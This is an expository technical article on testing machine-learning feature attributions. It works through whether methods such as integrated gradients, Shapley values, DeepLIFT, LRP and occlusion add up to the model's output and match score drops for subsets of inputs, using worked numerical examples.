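# Testing feature attributions: do they add up to the model's output, and do they rank the inputs correctly?

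## What does an attribution claim, and what can be checked?

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. When an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution method returns a number for every pixel. When a bank's model scores a loan application, the method returns one number for the applicant's income, another for their debts, and so on. An input gets a positive number if it raised the output and a negative number if it lowered it. For images, software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap, with red for positive and blue for negative.

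People use attributions as evidence about why a model produced its output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, and a developer looking for the cause of an error. It also studies a legal use. US lenders who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and one bank has proposed a procedure that picks the reasons by their attributions. If the attributions are wrong, the applicant gets a false reason. This is a practical concern because dozens of methods exist and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), two of them will often rank the inputs behind a single output differently.

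### Score, feature and baseline

Attribution treats a model as a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a score, the single number to be explained. A classifier computes one score per class, and the one explained is usually the score of the class it picked. This can be either the probability or the logit, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The class then stays fixed, even if changing the input changes the model's prediction. If someone covers part of a photograph and the label changes from "fireboat" to "bridge", the score to be explained is still the fireboat score.

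A feature is any input that can receive credit, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. An attribution assigns every feature xi a number ai. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define ai as the contribution of xi to the score relative to a baseline, a second input x′ that represents the absence of the features. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Most models need a value for every feature, so whoever computes the attribution has to choose a value for each absent one. Common choices are a black image, the average of the dataset, or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition rules out a doctored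 photograph of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant", since the attributions would then partly describe the microscope.

Attributions describe only the model. A large attribution to income means that the lender's model relied on income. Whether a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that answering it from attributions requires assumptions that users rarely state.

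### The effect of a small change and the size of a contribution

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope gives the rate at which the score would rise if that feature alone increased by a tiny amount. It is easy to mistake a steep slope for a large contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

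C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar returns far more in the second investment. Suppose the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The first then contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, for a total of $115,000. (The paper prints the $10,000 as 1,000, a misprint, since the total needs 10,000.) The second investment ranks higher by slope but lower by contribution, and both rankings are correct. An investor would use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to explain where the $115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, which can be confusing because most of the literature uses "local" for any explanation of a single output.

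Slopes and contributions also have different units, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. A slope is measured in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output, so only contributions could sensibly add up to a score.

In a nonlinear model, the slope for a feature can be 0 even when the feature affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although x is the only feature and accounts for the whole rise.

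Mamalakis and colleagues give another example, y = sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where the slopes are 1 and 0. They give the contributions as 0 and 1, because the sine term supplies nothing and the cosine term supplies the whole output of 1. This compares the cosine term with no term at all. If the baseline is zero instead, both contributions are 0, because the input and the baseline are the same point. The size of a contribution therefore depends on what counts as absence.

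### The methods that researchers compare

The plain gradient, or saliency map, ranks features by how steeply the model's output changes with each one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to highlight the parts of an image that affect the score for a given class. The standard version drops the gradient's sign, so it cannot separate pixels that count for the class from pixels that count against it.

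Gradient times input multiplies each feature's slope by its value, which converts slopes into amounts of output. On the investment model it returns exactly 105,000 and 10,000, because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, allows for slopes that vary. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

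ai = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sarpong and Commey show how much the attributions depend on the baseline, using the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the method assigns ½ to each feature. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input.

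DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much each internal unit differs between the two runs. It then passes the difference in the score backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share proportional to the difference it fed forward. In effect, this replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input.

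Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it starts from the score itself, called relevance. It passes each unit's relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their weighted activations. LRP is a family of such rules, and Ancona and colleagues proved that one of the common ones gives the same numbers as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

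Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how the output changes, without using slopes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied it to an image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The simplest version replaces one feature at a time with the baseline and credits that feature with the drop in score. The resulting map depends on the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues covered a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

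Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. If we add features one by one to an empty input, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when we add it, taken over all possible orders. The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with each extra feature, so software has to estimate the values when there are more than about twenty features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model outputs. SHAP assigns each subset of features the model's expected output when only the values in that subset are known.

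LIME fits a linear model around one input. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off (words deleted, or patches of an image replaced by an average of neighbouring pixels) and records their scores. It then fits the linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients are the attributions, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains.

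Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. For each map in a late layer, it averages the gradient of the class score over the map's positions and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image. Grad-CAM therefore assigns credit to regions, and its values do not divide the score among pixels.

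### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two, which they consider dangerous. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

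Checking whether people work better with the explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words were picked at random and did not reflect how the model reached its answers.

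Human annotations also cannot show which parts of an input a model used. A common test draws a box around the object in a photograph and measures how much of the credit falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues found credit on the leaf beneath a cabbage butterfly, and a classifier may well use the leaf. Mamalakis and colleagues had the same problem with weather maps on which experts had marked atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour. Their network classified each map as having no rivers, one, or two or more, and it was right 62% of the time. With errors on more than a third of the maps, it is very unlikely that the network identified rivers the way the experts did.

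A trained network does not come with true attributions to compare against, partly because it is complex. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers must rely on proxies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a human judge who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one.

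A second reason, probably deeper than complexity, is that even a function simple enough to write on one line may have no natural division of its output among its features. Being able to inspect every weight in a network and compute its score for any input doesn't remove this problem. If a function is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's share relative to a baseline is the change in its own term. When features interact, as in a product, the formula no longer determines each feature's share. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about faithfulness, arguing that the word names a relation that is only partly specified, which an evaluator has to complete by choosing which comparisons count and how to combine them.

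The lack of a true answer also makes surprising results hard to interpret. Suppose a heatmap for "fireboat" highlights the water. The classifier may rely on water, or the attribution method may have assigned the credit incorrectly. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the image.

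### An example with three features

A small function is enough to show what the tests have to work with. Take

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2

at the input (2, 3, 5), with zero as the baseline for every feature. The score is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and x3 plays no part in the function. Here are three candidate attributions.

| Source of the numbers | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 0 |
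| Occlusion; gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Equal division | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For integrated gradients, the slope for x1 equals the current value of x2, which grows from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x1, which is 2, gives an attribution of 3. The slope for x2 averages 1 and x2 changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. Shapley values with this baseline are also 3 for each input. Changing x1 from its baseline value adds 6 if x2 has already been changed and nothing if it hasn't, for an average of 3.

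Occlusion sets x1 to zero, which lowers the score from 6 to 0, so it attributes 6 to x1. The same procedure attributes 6 to x2. Gradient times input produces the same values, because the slopes at the input are 3, 2 and 0, and multiplying them by 2, 3 and 5 gives 6, 6 and 0. Equal division doesn't use the function and assigns each of the three inputs a third of the score.

Testers have no correct set of numbers to compare an attribution with, so they check what it implies. They can check whether the numbers add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline, a property known as completeness. They can do the same for part of the input, for instance by setting x1 and x3 to zero together and checking whether the combined credit of those two features matches the drop in score. Some researchers start from general rules of fair credit, such as equal credit for features with interchangeable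 roles and identical values, and prove which methods obey them for every function. Others remove features in order of credit and record how fast the score falls, although the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Experimenters can also build the model or its data so that they know beforehand which features the output depends on.

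## Do the attributions add up to the model's output?

Completeness, the first check mentioned above, has a simple formula:

a1 + a2 + … + ad = f(x) − f(x′)

If a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.8 and the baseline applicant a score of 0.3, the attributions to income, debts and the other columns must add up to 0.5. This property has several names. Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta", which comes from DeepLIFT, and "efficiency", a game theory term meaning that the players share out the whole payoff. Others call it "conservation", which suits layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because each layer is supposed to pass on as much relevance as it receives.

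### Why integrated gradients and Shapley values add up

For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which states that integrating a function's slope over an interval gives the function's total change. Let α run from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x, and write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the score along the way. Then g(0) is the score at the baseline and g(1) is the score at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is a sum with one term per feature, in which the feature's own slope multiplies the speed at which the feature is moving:

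g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which is f(x) − f(x′). On the right, the integral of each term is the integrated-gradients attribution of that term's feature. The attributions therefore sum to the difference in score between x and x′.

For f = x1·x2 from the previous section, with input (2, 3, 5) and a zero baseline, the score along the line is 2α × 3α = 6α². The terms for x1 and x2 are both 6α, and each integrates to 3, the attribution found earlier.

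Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the same theorem covers any piecewise smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line. The path can even double back on itself. Methods that integrate gradients along such a path are called path methods, and all of them are complete. The function must be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling qualify. A decision tree doesn't, because its score jumps between flat steps. Since its slopes are zero almost everywhere, integrated gradients would give every feature zero even when the score had changed.

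For Shapley values, the proof needs only subtraction. Choose an order and switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the input, crediting each feature with the change in score when it switches. In the order x1, x2, x3, the credits are

[f(2,0,0) − f(0,0,0)] + [f(2,3,0) − f(2,0,0)] + [f(2,3,5) − f(2,3,0)]

or 0, 6 and 0. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to f(2,3,5) − f(0,0,0) = 6. The same happens in every order, and an average of totals that all equal 6 is also 6.

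Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders therefore gets the total right after a single order, even though the shares at that point, (0, 6, 0), are still far from the true (3, 3, 0). So a correct sum doesn't show that the software has sampled enough orders. It is tempting to sample too few, because a single order for a 100-by-100 image takes about 10,000 runs of the network.

SHAP starts from the model's average output because no feature values are known at that point. SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output.

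### Why there has to be a baseline

Requiring attributions to add up to the score itself, with no baseline subtracted, contradicts another reasonable rule, that a feature which never affects the score gets zero credit. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove this in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Suppose a model returns 0.7 for every loan applicant. No column of the application affects the score, so every attribution is 0 and so is their sum. Without a baseline, the sum would have to be 0.7. Subtracting the baseline score, which is also 0.7, makes the required sum 0 and removes the contradiction.

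The proof depends on both rules. Equal division could still share out the 0.7, but only by giving credit to columns that do nothing.

Most neural networks have a constant part, because their layers add fixed numbers, called biases, whatever the input is. LRP starts from the whole score, including the part that comes from the biases. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analysed, the biases can absorb some of the relevance, and the attributions of the input features then add up to too little or too much. Picking a baseline with a score near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, helps here because the attributions then add up to roughly the score itself and can be read as shares of it.

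The correct total also depends on the baseline. In the three-feature example, it is 6 for the zero baseline. If the baseline sets x1 and x2 to 1, the baseline score is 1 and the correct total is 5. No single set of attributions can be complete for both baselines, so a claim of completeness means little unless the baseline is specified.

### Measuring the error

The completeness error is the absolute gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in score:

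error = | Σi ai − (f(x) − f(x′)) |

Even a method with a proof of completeness can have a non-zero error in practice, because software replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each step. In the three-feature example, the slope of the score along the line is 12α, so this sum comes to

(1/m) × Σk 12k/m = 6 + 6/m, with k running from 1 to m.

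With 10 steps the total is 6.6 instead of 6, and each active feature gets 3.3 instead of 3. With 50 steps the total is 6.12. The totals are too high because the slope rises along the line and the software evaluates it at the high end of every step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the usual 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network.

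Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the completeness error of this calculation equals the numerical error in the integral of g′. They conclude that the completeness error is a fair proxy for the error from using too few steps. However, the proof only covers the total, and errors in individual attributions can cancel. For f = x1² − x2² at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the true attributions are 1 and −1. With 10 steps the software returns 1.1 and −1.1, so both are off by 10% but the completeness error is exactly zero.

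People often divide the completeness error by the difference in score to get a relative error they can compare across inputs or models. For the same function, that difference is 0, so the ratio is undefined. For inputs that score close to the baseline, the ratio can be very large even when the error is tiny. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) borrow a solution from forecasting. They divide the sum of the absolute errors over a batch of inputs by the sum of the absolute differences in score, so a single input with almost no difference can't dominate the result.

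Testers also have to specify which output the attributions should add up to. Suppose a two-class model's logit goes from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the input, so the probability goes from 0.5 to about 0.98. Complete attributions for the logit add up to 4, and complete attributions for the probability add up to about 0.48. Comparing the logit attributions with the change in probability would give an error of about 3.5, even though they are complete. The choice of output can also change each feature's share of the total. In a classifier with many classes, a feature that raises every class's logit by 3 gets an attribution of 3 for the logit and 0 for the probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. Sarpong and Commey define the score as the logit, while *Soft Local Completeness*, by Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, uses class probabilities.

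Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a completeness test that uses logits and a black baseline by default. The test returns only true or false for each input, so if the target is 6, sums of 6.6 and 60 both fail with no indication of how large the error is. The default settings also normalise the attributions by their maximum before the test. For integrated gradients on the three-feature example, this turns (3, 3, 0) into (1, 1, 0), which adds up to 2 and fails. Normalising is harmless for drawing a heatmap, but anyone testing the original sum has to switch it off.

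### Exact and nearly exact sums

Reading the slope at better places can remove the numerical error. In the three-feature example, the slope along the line is 12α, and a single reading at the midpoint gives the exact answer, 6. This is the simplest case of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places and weights m readings so that they integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly.

Feng and colleagues designed a network that, unlike an ordinary one, is a polynomial. Their model, PolyGIN, is a graph neural network, which takes as input a set of linked nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. It replaces the usual nonlinear units with z + θz², where the network learns θ during training. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so four blocks give a degree of at most 16 and slopes of degree at most 15. Eight readings are therefore enough. In their experiments, the completeness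 error fell to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic at eight readings, while with three standard integration rules the error approached zero gradually as the number of readings grew.

PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five datasets. The guarantee requires a polynomial score, so it doesn't apply to networks with ReLUs, softmax probabilities or standard attention layers.

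Feng and colleagues also applied ordinary integrated gradients, with 50 readings, to the same PolyGIN models and measured how the predictions changed when they removed or kept the top-ranked nodes. The results were nearly identical to those of the exact calculation. Once the error is small, reducing it further doesn't noticeably improve the ranking, at least on these models. Feng and colleagues caution that an exact sum doesn't guarantee agreement with what people know to be the right explanation.

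Michiels and colleagues accept a larger error so that they can credit the known causes of a model's inputs. In genetics, a protein called a transcription factor may control the activity of a gene, and a model that takes both as inputs may rely mostly on the gene. Their method, causal integrated gradients, uses a graph of known causes to move some of the gene's credit to the transcription factor, so even a feature the model does not use can receive credit. In theory the total stays correct because the method only regroups the terms of the same integral. The proof holds for any causal graph the user supplies, so a wrong graph would assign credit to the wrong genes without changing the sum.

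In practice, the causal method has to estimate some additional slopes numerically. On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and 100 steps, its relative error was between 0.14% and 0.20%, and it roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. Ordinary integrated gradients had a relative error below one part in ten million on the same data. This was an easy test for it because the model was a lasso regression, which is linear. A linear model's slopes are the same everywhere, so any number of steps gives the exact total apart from rounding error. On a neural network that used the activity of 6,941 genes to predict whether immune cells had been exposed to interferon, the median absolute errors were 0.0675 for the causal method and 0.0033 for the ordinary one.

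Michiels and colleagues think errors of this size are unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on how the attributions rank the features. This is plausible for an error of 0.2%. The error of 0.0675 is harder to judge, because they give no relative error for the gene data, where differences in score are often near zero.

### Which methods add up?

Path methods and Shapley values add up by construction. For the others, completeness depends on the model.

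| Method | Models for which the sum is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and other path methods | Any continuous model with slopes almost everywhere, apart from numerical error |
| Shapley values | Any model |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | Networks that don't multiply activations together |
| LRP (ε rule), zero baseline | As for DeepLIFT, and also without biases and with nonlinear units that return 0 for an input of 0 |
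| Gradient times input, zero baseline | Linear models; ReLU networks without biases or multiplications |
| Occlusion | Models that are a sum of separate terms, one per feature |

Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods in the table and one-at-a-time occlusion give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline, so they all pass. When inputs interact, the methods no longer all agree. Occlusion and gradient times input both return (6, 6, 0) on the three-feature example, which adds up to 12, although the score is 6. Occlusion counts the interaction twice because removing either factor makes the whole product zero.

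Gradient times input reaches 12 for a different reason. If doubling every input doubles the score, as in a ReLU network without biases, the slopes multiplied by the inputs add up to exactly the score. When the score is the product of two inputs, doubling both quadruples it, and gradient times input adds up to twice the score. A bias can also make the sum differ from the score. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the score is 2 and the baseline score is 0, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives 3.

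DeepLIFT was designed to handle such cases. Its substitute for the ReLU's slope is 2/3 here, and 3 × 2/3 gives the correct 2. Ancona and colleagues found that it fails when a network multiplies activations. Their example is

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

At the input (3, 2) with a zero baseline, h rises from 0 to 2 × 2 = 4. The Rescale rule gives the first ReLU a multiplier of 2/3 and the second a multiplier of 1. It has no special rule for the product, so Ancona and colleagues' formulation uses the ordinary gradient there. The gradient for each factor is the value of the other factor, which is 2. The attribution of x1 is 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4, and that of x2 is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. They add up to 8, twice the change in h. Integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4.

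Multiplications of this kind are common. LSTMs, which are networks for text and other sequences, use them as gates to control how much information passes through. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients on simpler networks, but the two methods diverged on an LSTM that classified film reviews.

### Why a correct sum proves little

Completeness is a single equation, however many features there are. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it fixes the sum of the 10,000 attributions, but 9,999 of them can still take any value. Dividing the total equally among the features satisfies completeness for every model, input and baseline, and uses only the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. In the three-feature example, equal division gives (2, 2, 2), which has the correct sum but assigns a third of the credit to a feature the function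 ignores.

Anyone can also force an attribution to pass. Weiss Haddad and colleagues describe the adjustment, which multiplies every attribution by the same factor:

(f(x) − f(x′)) / Σi ai

Rescaling works whenever the original sum isn't zero. They mention a flat map, which has the same value at every pixel and explains nothing. In the three-feature example, (0, 0, 1) also passes, because it becomes (0, 0, 6). Rescaling can also reverse the ranking. If a method returns (1, −3, 0), the sum is −2 and the factor is −3, so the rescaled attributions are (−3, 9, 0).

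Weiss Haddad and colleagues conclude that completeness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good explanation. They argue that it isn't necessary because several well-regarded methods lack it and still do well in other tests. The strength of that argument depends on how far those tests can be trusted. They propose requiring approximate completeness in many parts of the image as well as in the whole.

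Methods that pass without any adjustment can still divide the output differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives x1 the entire credit of 1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the point. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input is added, whichever one that is. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either one seems somewhat subjective.

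The choice of path alone can make the shares almost arbitrary. In the three-feature example, a path that raises x1 first and x2 second gives (0, 6, 0), while the opposite order gives (6, 0, 0). A path that doubles back can do stranger things:

1. Raise x2 from 0 to 3 while x1 is 0. The score stays at 0.
2. Raise x1 to 4, beyond its final value. The score climbs to 12, and x1 gets 12.
3. Lower x2 to 0. The score falls back to 0, and x2 gets −12.
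4. Lower x1 to 2. The score stays at 0.
5. Raise x2 to 3 again. The score rises to 6, and x2 gets 6.

The attributions are 12 for x1 and −6 for x2. They add up to 6 as required, but x2 has a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the score when the inputs are positive. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness and several other common rules don't exclude such paths, and add a rule against negative attributions in functions that never decrease.

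Changing the baseline also changes the shares, and can even reverse the ranking while the sum stays correct. Suppose the baseline in the three-feature example sets x1 and x2 to 1 instead of 0. Along the new line, x1 changes by 1 while x2 averages 2, so the attribution to x1 is 2. x2 changes by 2 while x1 averages 1.5, so the attribution to x2 is 3. These add up to the correct total of 5, and x2 now ranks first. If the baseline is instead 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, the attributions are 5 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 6, and x1 ranks first.

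This problem is well known in images. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a photograph of a blackbird, where the black pixels may well be what the model recognises. The attributions still have the correct sum, but all the credit goes to the other pixels. One common remedy is to average the attributions from a black and a white baseline. The averaged attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the two baselines.

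Sarpong and Commey treat both the path and the baseline as modelling choices that a study should report. Checking the sum can't detect a poor choice of either.

### What a failed check reveals

A large completeness error is more informative than a small one. If a method's attributions provably add up but the computed ones don't, something went wrong in the computation or the check. The software may have taken too few steps, computed gradients for the wrong class, or used one baseline for the attributions and another for the check. Each of these usually changes the sum. A small error doesn't rule out mistakes that only move credit between inputs, such as swapping two columns of a table, because they leave the sum unchanged.

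The error can also reveal that part of the output has not been attributed to any input. Suppose a model takes a photograph and a caption, and a developer moves both from their baselines but computes integrated gradients only for the pixels. The sum of the pixel attributions will then generally differ from the total change in output by the caption's contribution.

Completeness matters most when people use the attributions as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit record. If a premium is $600 above the baseline and the attributions add up to $450, a quarter of the increase is unexplained. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, they reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Percentages like these make sense only if the attributions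 add up to the score.

The "completeness score" measures how much of a language model's computation researchers can explain with an attribution graph, a method Anthropic introduced in its 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace influence from the words of a prompt, through the model's internal steps, to its output. To draw one, researchers replace part of the model with a transcoder, a component trained to imitate that part using units that are easier to interpret. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The completeness score is the share of the influence entering the graph's nodes that comes from explained sources rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through explained units. *Automated Attribution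 Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines versions of both scores for grouped units. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports typical values of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement in two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The gap between the two scores can widen when the transcoder no longer fits the model. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06. The researchers attribute this to error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer reproduce.

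## Do they also add up for parts of the input?

If a lender's model credits 0.3 to income and 0.2 to debts, it is natural to expect the score to fall by 0.5 when both return to their baseline values. Completeness doesn't guarantee this, because it only constrains the sum over all features. Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n that covers parts of the input as well. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in score when those features are removed:

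Σi∈S ai = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to the baseline)

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 because it defines each attribution as the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is removed. When n is the total number of features, the only set to check is the full set, so sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

### Why one number per feature is not enough

The three-feature example has few enough sets of features to check them all. The function is x1·x2, evaluated at the input (2, 3, 5) with a zero baseline.

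| Features removed | Drop in score | Integrated gradients (3, 3, 0) | Occlusion (6, 6, 0) | Equal division (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| x2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| x1, x3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| x2, x3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

No attribution can match the column of drops for more than one of the three sizes. For n = 1, the only solution is (6, 6, 0). For n = 2, every pair has to add up to 6, so the only solution is (3, 3, 3), which gives credit to a feature that the function doesn't use. For n = 3, all three attributions have to add up to 6, but the solutions for n = 1 and n = 2 add up to 12 and 9.

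The mismatch arises because x1 and x2 interact. Once x1 is gone, removing x2 does not lower the output any further, but x2 adds the same amount to a sum of attributions whether or not x1 is still there. The mismatch grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have seven non-empty subsets and twenty have more than a million, but an attribution for twenty features has only twenty numbers to match them.

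Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone, and sensitivity-n for larger n requires these drops to add up. They do so only if each feature contributes separately. A feature's contribution can still be curved. For example, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on x1² + x2² with a zero baseline. Gradient times input fails on this function because the slope of x² is 2x, so multiplying by the input gives 2x², twice the correct amount.

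### How close do the methods come?

Since exact agreement is impossible for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how well the sums of attributions track the drops in score. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, set the features in each set to zero, and computed the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops. They repeated this for values of n from one to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. The models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), larger photographs (ImageNet) and film reviews (IMDB).

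Occlusion did best when n was small, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as n grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which capture more of the joint effect of many features. In their example of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high credit to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in order of credit, occlusion's order changed the score more at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. This is probably because no single pixel in the middle matters much, while altering many of them together removes evidence for a zero.

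The results also depended on the model. For a very shallow network trained on the film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation reached its maximum for almost every n, which suggests that the network treated each word almost independently. On Inception V3, the large network for ImageNet, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a feature's effect wrong.

### What a correlation does not detect

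A Pearson correlation measures how close two quantities come to a straight-line relationship, whatever the line's slope and intercept. In the three-feature example, removing each feature alone lowers the output by 6, 6 and 0. The attributions (6, 6, 0) match these drops exactly, (3, 3, 0) are half as large, and (103, 103, 100) are far too large, but all three have a correlation of 1 with the drops. When all the sets of removed features have the same size, adding a constant to every attribution changes every sum by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same.

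The correlation can also be undefined because the drops don't vary. In the example, removing any two features lowers the score by 6, so the correlation is undefined even for (3, 3, 3), which predicts all three drops exactly. It is also undefined when n covers all the features, because there is only one set to remove. The experiment of Ancona and colleagues therefore could not have measured completeness.

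Many evaluations use this kind of correlation and call it "faithfulness correlation". The single-feature version removes one feature at a time and correlates the attributions with the drops in the model's output. Occlusion gets a perfect score because its attributions are those drops, as long as the drops vary and the test uses the same baseline as occlusion. The sampled-subset version draws random sets of a fixed size and correlates their summed attributions with the drops. This is the experiment above at a single value of n, so changing the size can change which method ranks first.

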